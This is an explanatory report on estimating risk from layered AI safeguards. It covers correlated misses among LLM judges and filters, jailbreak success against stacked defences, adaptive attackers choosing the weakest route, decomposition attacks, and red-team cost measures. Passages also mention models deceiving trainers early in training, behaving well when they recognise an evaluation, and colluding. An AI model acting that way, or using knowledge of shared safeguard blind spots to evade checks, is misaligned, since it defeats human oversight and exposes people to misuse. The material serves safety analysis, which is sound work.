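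In Yang's tests, a safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Yang took each set of three judges, listed the dangerous actions that all three missed, and counted how many a further safeguard would catch. Over the four sets, the rule filter caught 86 and the judge left out of each set caught 22, with some actions counted more than once. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because the judges already caught every additional action the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, caught nine that the judges had missed.

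### How far Yang's result goes

Yang did not show that the rule filter and the judges fail independently. With 7 joint misses in 560 cases, the true joint miss rate for similar actions could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also set a formal test before calculating its result. A pair passed only if the data showed that a miss by one safeguard changes the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. After Yang corrected for running the test four times, no pair of rule filter and judge passed. For the rule filter and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a miss by one multiplying the odds of a miss by the other by anything from a third to ten. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges that plainly failed together, so Yang rejected the looser test as evidence of independence.

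Independence also adds little safety if the safeguard misses many dangerous actions. A filter that blocked half of all actions at random would be independent of every judge, but it would still let through half of what they missed. Yang's rule filter had a similar miss rate, 52.9% of dangerous actions, on one of the three collections of test actions, which covered cloud accounts, software supply chains and other areas its rules did not target. It missed about 6% on each of the other two, but its developers had tuned it on one of those and patched it after seeing failures on the other. The overall miss rate of 13.4% therefore depends on the share of unfamiliar cases in the tests.

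The near-independence did not fully hold on another team's test cases either. Of 558 risky pieces of code, the rule filter missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairings of the rule filter with a judge were about midway between failing independently and always failing together. Pairs of judges were again much closer to always failing together.

It is unclear why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any safeguard to catch, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, or the judges may share a flaw that comes from similar training. This matters to developers because retraining one judge on different data could remove a shared flaw but might not make a hard case easier. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other safeguards missed it, and estimated that difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which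 safeguards supplied the score and what counted as a miss. Yang concludes that the data cannot settle the question. The tests did not show one suspected shared flaw, a weakness against disguised commands. Actions that disguised a command, for example by encoding it, got past two judges together less often than plain ones did, although there were few such cases.

A safeguard could allow an action, block it or send it to a human for review, and the results depended on whether review counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review. It missed 1.4% and was the best judge if those count as catches, but missed 9.8% and was an ordinary judge if they don't. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time. The right definition depends on whether somebody reads the referred cases and decides them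 correctly. Yang had no data on this, so a developer who accepts the 1.4% figure is assuming that its reviewers do.

Individual miss rates changed considerably when Yang repeated the test. The Sonnet judge missed 17% of dangerous actions in one version and 4% in an older one. In one round of testing, Anthropic's service answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to another judge with a different version from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those batches the change showed only in a field recording the model's name. The pattern of joint failure was steadier. With every version fixed, two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and a rule filter with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18, close to the first results. The difference between the two kinds of pair is therefore more believable than any single miss rate in the study.

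### Judges from different companies

Yang tested whether a judge from another company would be more independent by pairing a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the other four judges. These pairs gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than two Claude models together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the same hope on a larger panel. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

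effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel of nine judges was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6, where φ is the correlation between judges' errors.

A majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Each of the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

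These effective votes describe a panel that decides by majority. If any one judge can block an action, the relevant measure is how often all the judges are wrong together. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while multiplying their error rates predicts far less than one. By Yang's formula, nine judges that are all wrong 5.1% of the time are equivalent to about 2.6 layers.

Kohli's task did not test safety, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on a dataset of safety comparisons, where six leading judges were worth 1.96 votes. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, brought the panel to eleven judges but only 3.11 votes. The leading models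 shared fewer errors with the open-weight models than with each other, so a developer can gain from adding a quite different model.

Two larger studies suggest that the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies. The paper also found correlated errors among 20 models that rated how well résumés matched a job.

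This agreement rate covers only the questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happened, so it is not a joint miss rate. For two safeguards that can only allow or block, the rate would always be 100%, because there is only one way to miss a dangerous action. The result is better evidence that models share misconceptions than of how often two safeguards would fail together.

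Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure how similar models' mistakes are after removing the effect of accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. So the researchers subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance, and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. The tests were all multiple choice, and the researchers note that judging free text may be different.

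Shared mistakes can also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. If the model that judges whether a chatbot's answers are harmful shares a blind spot with one of the chatbot's safeguards, the developer will underestimate both that safeguard's miss rate and the joint miss rate.

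Majority voting makes poor use of disagreement between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If any one safeguard can block a case, the only cases that get through are those every safeguard misses, like the 1.6% of questions that all 15 models got wrong. However, each added safeguard brings its own false alarms.

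Safeguards of different kinds can still make the same errors, so the rule filter's results do not necessarily apply to other combinations. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and that auditors should measure how the models behave.

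### Testing the assembled safeguards

Yang could work out joint misses from separate records because each safeguard only read the action and gave a verdict, without changing what the others saw. When safeguards do change what others see, for example by adding instructions to the user's request, separate records may not predict what the whole set will do.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Two were probes, two were filters that look for odd wording, and one was a separate classifier. The sixth added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the seventh scrambled some characters in several copies of the request and took the majority result. The researchers used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests past each safeguard in turn, and they repeated the test three times.

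Yang cites an earlier version of the study, which reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 among fifteen pairs of safeguards. Some of the attacks in that version shared random numbers, which could make two safeguards' failures look more alike than they were. The revised version reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs that exclude the separate classifier, which blocked nearly everything.

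When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the model without safeguards, the runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Much of the correlation between safeguards arose because the model answered some harmful requests readily and others hardly ever, whichever safeguard was in place. Allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation, but only 34% on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily. Alotaibi and Ahmed, like Yang, could not show that the safeguards shared a flaw, but they did not find them to be independent either.

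A high correlation can also mean that neither safeguard is doing anything. The researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, and two safeguards blocked none of them. Those two safeguards' failures therefore matched perfectly, both with each other and with those of the unprotected model. Without results from the unprotected model, an analyst might have attributed the match to a shared blind spot.

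Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards as one system. They left out the separate classifier because so few attacks succeeded with it in place that nothing else was measurable. The six remaining safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Based on the separate tests, 47% would be expected, since that was the share of requests on which the attack had beaten all six one at a time. Combining the safeguards therefore lowered the attack success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the expected 18.

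Some of that gap may come from chance in the attack. To count towards the 47%, the attack had to succeed on the same request six times, but it had to beat the assembled safeguards only once. With no safeguards, it succeeded 74% of the time, and a correlation of 0.62 implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. So an estimate built from separate runs can understate the attack's success rate even when the safeguards do not affect each other. The practical consequence for a developer is the same in either case, because the estimate is too optimistic.

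Harmless requests give clearer evidence that safeguards interfere with each other, because no attack is involved. When the seven safeguards ran one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused at least once. When all seven ran together, 83 were refused, including 23 that had not been refused in any of the separate runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the safeguards that alter the request or the model's instructions. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the combined safeguards refused all but two, so a developer who had accepted each safeguard's false-alarm rate separately would have ended up with a nearly useless chatbot.

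The tests used small, old models and one set of requests, so a commercial system may behave quite differently. Even so, the case for testing the safeguards together doesn't depend on the exact figures. Testing each safeguard separately takes little work and shows which ones have any effect, but only a test of the assembled system includes their effects on each other.

Such a test becomes less informative as the safeguards get better. On Llama-2, all seven together let through none of 300 attacks. These attacks were not independent, because they covered the same 100 requests three times, but even if they had been, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. The separate classifier alone had let through only 1.3%, so the test could hardly show whether the other six safeguards added anything. It is also impossible to estimate correlations between failures when a safeguard almost never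 fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this an open problem, and it affects the systems for which a developer would want to claim a very low joint miss rate.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Some dangers are too rare, or too far in the future, for anyone to measure how often safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead reasoned about which of seven techniques would fail under the same conditions. These techniques aim to make an AI system want the right things, or at least behave as if it did.

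Dung and Mai asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions:

- The technique costs so much that developers don't use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
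- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Conditions under which it could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings of a model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| Training on another AI's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 | 0 |
| Debate between two AIs in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
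| Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques fit easily into how companies already train models, and they share five weaknesses. Combining them would therefore add little protection if, for example, models learned early to deceive their trainers. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly defeats both is dangerous carry-over from training, which also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses on paper, but one weakness is that companies may find them too expensive to use.

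Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the individual entries in their table deserve limited weight because the table and text disagree in places. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. In the discussion, they describe early deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although they also list dangerous carry-over from training in the table and the detailed analysis. They also chose to look for general weaknesses that many techniques might share and left out those specific to one technique, so the table tends to make the techniques look more alike than a full list would.

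Dung and Mai's table also doesn't give the probability of each condition, or the probability that a technique fails if the condition arises, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. It is more useful as a list of possible common causes. For example, an analyst who had treated three training methods as separate safeguards in a fault tree could add early deception as a single event that might defeat all three. The analyst would still need a probability for that event, which neither the table nor any of the measured correlations provides. Early deception would also be a reason to doubt the tests behind the tree, since a model that deceives its trainers may behave well whenever it recognises an evaluation.

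## Failures that an adversary looks for

The third assumption behind multiplying miss rates is that no adaptive attacker is studying the safeguards and changing approach in response. Yang's tests had no such attacker, since the dangerous actions stayed the same however the safeguards responded.

An engineer can measure how often server faults take a classifier offline by counting outages. But the probability that an attacker succeeds depends on what the attacker knows, wants and can spend, which tests of the safeguards alone don't reveal.

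### Three routes past the safeguards

Suppose a chatbot accepts requests as typed text, speech or uploaded documents, and its safeguards miss 1% of harmful requests in text, 1% in speech and 20% in documents.

| Who is trying | Chance of getting through at least once |
|---|---|
| Someone who picks a route at random and tries once | 7.3% |
| Someone who knows that documents are the weak route and tries once | 20% |
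| The same person after ten independent tries | 89% |
| Someone who knows nothing and tries each route ten times | 91% |

If harmful requests arrive evenly by the three routes, the developer can truthfully report an average miss rate of 7.3%. But an attacker who knows the weakest route will get through 20% of the time with one try and 89% of the time with ten (1 − 0.8^10). The person in the last row doesn't know which route is weakest, but makes up for that with three times as many tries.

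These figures assume independent tries. If a safeguard always treats the same request the same way, repeating a failed request gains nothing, but a request that has worked once will keep working.

Adaptive attacks have beaten published defences with low reported failure rates. Yang therefore warns developers not to rely on the rule filter and the judges failing almost independently when an attacker looks for cases that both miss.

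### The dispute over terrorism risk

The US Department of Homeland Security faced the same problem in 2006, when it completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents with a method borrowed from nuclear safety. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, an event tree followed each possible attack through 17 stages. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including those where terrorists choose a target or weapon. A typical path through the tree had a probability of about one in 10 billion, which the software multiplied by a death toll in the tens of thousands or more.

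DHS asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the method. In 2008 the council advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. Its central objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the DHS model would raise the estimated deaths from an attack with that agent but not the estimated chance that terrorists would choose it.

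The reviewers also expected both sides to change their behaviour after any attack, which would make the old probabilities useless. DHS had included a stage for repeated attacks, with a formula for how many a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. A group with a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack would carry out 10 on average, but the original formula gave 1.25 and a corrected version gave 91. Even the right formula assumes that the group's chances are still 90% after nine attacks, so the reviewers recommended dropping the stage.

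Five of the reviewers, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), also argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that multiplying many small probabilities makes a threat look trivial. They said that experts using this method before 11 September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as a weapon, and dismissed the risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, because multiplying does not hide the risk if the analyst then adds up all the paths. A thousand targets with a one-in-a-thousand chance each still add up to one expected attack. The better objection is that terrorists look for the paths that do the most damage, so an average over all paths will understate the harm.

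In its reply, DHS accepted most but not all of the review's conclusions and said it had already acted on several. It attached papers including a May 2008 letter disputing the recommendation on intelligent adversaries, and a poll of risk experts by Ezell and von Winterfeldt.

Ezell and colleagues published a fuller defence in 2010. They favoured a formula that many security agencies used:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

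They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is no different in this respect from earthquakes or engineering failures. This position is reasonable, because people can be uncertain about a stranger's decision just as they can about whether a valve will fail, and a government with a limited budget has to rank threats somehow.

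### What the attacker knows and the defender doesn't

Brown and Cox (2011), one of whom, Gerald Brown, had been a 2008 reviewer, replied with a series of small counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In the first example, experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult, so the attacks that the experts rated most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker might choose whatever the experts ranked first, in which case any ranking would turn out to be right, even a random one.

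Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. An attacker who goes by these chances alone will choose B, so the defender should protect against B. But the attacker might do research first and find out whether a plan will work. The table gives the expected deaths based on their numbers.

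| Defence | Attacker can't do research | Attacker can find out whether B will work | Attacker can find out about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, which the 30% and 60% don't include. On Brown and Cox's own numbers, the last case seems no safer for the defender than the one where the attacker can research only B. The attacker strikes less often, but every strike succeeds, and the expected deaths are no lower. Brown and Cox describe this case as the safest because the attacker sometimes learns that neither plan will work and does nothing. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by taking a fall in blocked requests as a sign of safety, when attackers may just have stopped trying things that don't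 work.

In another of their examples, the defender's records show that 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did, so A looks like the greater weakness. The attacker also knows who carried out each attack.

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
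| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely to succeed for either group, and it looks safe only because the elite attackers have rarely tried it. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers move to B, their success rates will roughly double. A chatbot's developer could misread its logs in this way if skilled attackers happen to prefer one route and curious teenagers another.

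Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about counterexamples, but invented examples don't show how often the formula misleads in practice. The examples do show that a measured rate can't predict the effect of a new safeguard unless the analyst also considers how attackers will respond to it.

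The fault tree for the hospital attack has the same problem. A criminal using a researcher's stolen account added 0.05 percentage points to the total risk, and a perfect account monitor would have removed all of it. This assumes that a criminal stopped by the monitor will give up. If the criminal turns to the public chatbot instead, the safeguards there could miss as many as 5% of requests if they tend to fail together. At that rate, the extra risk would be 1% × 5% × 50%, or 0.025%, which cancels half of the monitor's risk reduction.

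### Treating the attack as a choice

Game theory offers a way to make the attacker's behaviour a result of the analysis. The analyst works backwards. For each defence the developer could build, the analyst finds the route that would then serve the attacker best, and the developer chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off:

minimise over defences d the maximum over routes a of Loss(d, a)

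One of the three techniques the 2008 reviewers proposed adds a third step, in which the defender responds to the attack with the resources its earlier investment made available. For example, an AI developer might block a new method of attack within hours because its staff had already built the tools to do so.

The best way to spend a budget can depend on whether the risk comes from chance or from an adversary. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the two in a mathematical model of sites that need protection. In their model, the defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect when the risk comes from chance, but spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when it comes from an adversary.

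Suppose that 98% of harmful requests to the three-route chatbot come as text, 1% as speech and 1% as documents. The average miss rate is then about 1.2%. Halving the miss rate for text would lower the average to 0.7%, while halving the miss rate for documents would lower it only to 1.1%, so a developer who cares about the average should work on text. But an informed attacker would then still get through 20% of the time, compared with 10% if the developer had worked on documents.

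The 2008 reviewers said their approach would give a conservative estimate, since it tests the defences against a hypothetical attacker who has planned around them. They did not present it as a forecast of what terrorists will do. It is therefore useful for choosing safeguards but awkward for estimating total risk, because a developer who adds a worst case for attackers to average rates for accidents gets a figure that is neither a worst case nor an average.

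Game theory in its standard form also assumes that each opponent is "hyperlogical", an assumption that *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) criticizes. Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise in which the analyst still treats the attacker as making choices, but assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that this method solves the problem for only one player, usually the defender, and doesn't look for an equilibrium between the two players.

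For example, the developer of the three-route chatbot might think that a given attacker has a 60% chance of being someone who picks a route at random and tries once, a 30% chance of knowing the weak route and trying once, and a 10% chance of knowing it and trying ten times. The overall chance of success is then

0.6 × 7.3% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 89% ≈ 19%

Nearly half of this total comes from the persistent attacker, whom the developer considered least likely. If that person's probability were 20% and the first person's 50%, the total would rise to about 27%. The method produces a best estimate that could go into a larger total, and it shows which guesses matter most, but it can't account for a kind of attacker the developer hasn't imagined.

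Brown and Cox recommend listing the sets of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than relying on a single set, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In their two-plan example, that means protecting lightly against both plans, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths in the cases above. The developer accepts less protection in the most likely case to avoid the worst result.

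### Harm from parts that each pass a check

Each attack so far has needed at least one safeguard to miss something harmful, but an attacker can sometimes succeed without any miss. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether people could misuse two AI models together when each was safe alone. Combinations of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did by itself. One model can do harmless tasks that require skill, while the other is less capable but also less careful.

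This is a problem for estimates that multiply miss rates because the stronger model may never give a harmful answer, in which case even a classifier with a miss rate of zero would have nothing to catch. The developer's evaluations could all be correct and still leave this risk out.

Attackers' ability to combine models also complicates the comparison with what is already available. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% if only one of two models is available and 10% if both are. Whichever company releases second adds nine percentage points, even if its model behaves perfectly. Neither company would discover this by testing its own model alone, and the second would have to know what the first model can do. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt recommend testing models in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

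Separate answers from a single model can add up in a similar way. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes how unsafe information leaks through answers that look safe. The problem is familiar from research on data privacy. Suppose a company has ten employees with an average salary of £50,000. After one leaves, the average for the other nine is £48,000. Neither average reveals anybody's pay, but together they show that the person who left earned £68,000.

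A safeguard that checks one answer at a time can't detect an attacker who splits a harmful request into questions with harmless answers, and its miss rate per answer doesn't measure this risk. The developer would need to look at whole conversations, or at everything an account has asked over several months. Even then, an attacker could divide the questions between accounts or companies. Blocking every harmless answer that might contribute to harm isn't realistic either, because most people who ask such questions have good reasons.

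### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders of layered safeguards can accept all this and still argue that the layers help. A safeguard that a determined person can beat may stop everyone less determined. Each layer can also make an attack take more time and money, and make it more likely that someone notices.

In the three-route example, an attacker with unlimited tries on the weak route is certain to get through eventually. Suppose the developer detects and bans the account after 10% of failed tries. The attacker's chance of success before a ban falls to 71%. If the developer bans the account after half of failed tries, the chance falls to 33%, even though the safeguards still miss 20% of requests. An attacker with three accounts would then have a 70% chance, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account.

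Safeguards have become harder to beat. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of testing. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). But they still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

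The more recent *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured effort by how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000.

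Costs like these should deter many people who act on impulse, but $14,000 is not much for a criminal gang, let alone a government. Testers found nothing up to that figure, so the real cost could be much higher. An attacker who can choose between models will prefer one that is cheap to attack if it is capable enough, just as an informed attacker prefers the weakest of three routes.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

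*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could use measurements of effort to argue that an AI assistant is safe enough. The developer has to show that, with safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from the assistant stays below a set threshold.

First, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, made up of people the developer employs to act as attackers, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. It then adjusts these curves for safeguards that it tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into one smooth trend.

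To estimate expected harm from this trend, a developer also needs to know how many people will try and how long they will persist. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year want the assistant's help with a serious attack.

| People | Hours each will spend | Chance of success | Chance if the safeguards take ten times as long to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.1% | Close to zero |
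| 90 | 10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 2% |

About 7.7 people succeed in an average year with the original safeguards, compared with about 0.3 with the stronger ones. The stronger safeguards take ten times as long to beat, but they reduce the number of successes by a factor of more than 25 because most people give up before they succeed. The developer would then multiply the number of successes by the chance that each leads to an attack and by the harm an attack would do.

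This calculation is a better guide to misuse than a product of miss rates, because it includes what attackers can spend and assumes that they normally keep trying. It still assumes that they work separately. With the stronger safeguards, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the 1,000 attackers finds a way through in a given year. If that person publishes the method and everybody else uses it before the developer reacts, the average number of successes rises from 0.3 to about 250 a year. If the developer blocks the method after ten others have used it, the average is only about 3. How quickly the developer responds can therefore matter as much as how strong the safeguards are, and the red team's curves don't measure response time.

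The red team must also represent the attackers well. Professional testers are probably more skilled than most people who would misuse a chatbot, which makes the estimate cautious. But they may have less time and less at stake than the few most dangerous attackers, who account for most of the successes in the table. If no tester spent more than 20 hours, the 50% figure for 100 hours is an extrapolation. The estimate also goes out of date when attackers get better tools or the developer changes the model.

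Finally, the curves count only the harmful requests that the experts thought to write. They leave out individually harmless requests that contribute to harm in combination, and kinds of attack that nobody on the team has considered.

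## Missing pathways and doubt about the argument itself

A fault tree omits any attack that nobody has considered, and leaving out a pathway can only make the risk estimate too low. The tree for the hospital attack had three pathways and a total risk of 0.075%. Suppose a fourth pathway, in which a supplier's software update carries hidden instructions to the hospital's AI agent, has a 0.1% chance of causing the harm. The true total is then about 0.175%, even though every figure for the first three pathways is correct.

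The fourth premise behind a multiplied figure is that the tree is complete and correctly built. More tests of the safeguards can't establish this, but an analyst can estimate how likely the whole analysis is to be wrong and include that probability in the answer.

### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of harm only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also depends on what happens if it isn't:

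P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the analysis is sound adds just under one in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. The overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Better measurements of the safeguards would hardly change it, because 99% of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed.

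With the same two guesses, the hospital tree's total would rise only from 0.075% to 0.084%. The formula matters most when the calculated risk is tiny, as it often is when it comes from multiplying several miss rates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from particle physics, where a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could show that the chance of a mistake in the argument is anywhere near that low, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the overall risk.

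Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that a flaw can also mean the true risk is lower, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. If there is only a 10% chance that the developer's figure of one in a million should be corrected, the average of the corrected and original figures, weighted by their probabilities, is about one in 90,000, or eleven times the original.

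### Where the two extra numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues use records of how often experts make mistakes to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

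Mistakes can also lie in the theory or the model rather than the calculation. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. This omission resembles a missing pathway more than an arithmetic error, and checking the calculation would not have revealed it.

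These rates come from medicine and physics, and an AI risk assessment could be more or less reliable. The number of steps in the argument also matters. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

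After the collider had run for five years, researchers found a flaw in that analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and the risk if the argument fails may still be very small.

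The chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is harder to estimate than the chance that the argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume so low a figure without a separate argument for it.

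*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same formula but describes the second number as the risk in the absence of the argument. This suggests asking what risk a sensible person would have estimated before reading the analysis. For a familiar type of reactor, that person could use the operating record. For a new AI model, the predecessor's record provides some evidence about common harms, but little about catastrophes that have never happened or abilities the predecessor lacked.

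A developer can partly account for doubt about the argument by naming particular flaws and recalculating. If the chatbot's three safeguards tend to fail together, the hospital tree's total could be 0.57% instead of 0.075%. If the developer gives this a 20% chance, the weighted average is about 0.17%. The developer still has to guess at an allowance for flaws that nobody has named. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such guesses on the grounds that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make the guess, but the developer should publish it separately so that readers can substitute their own.

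### Confidence in a claim and the risk of harm

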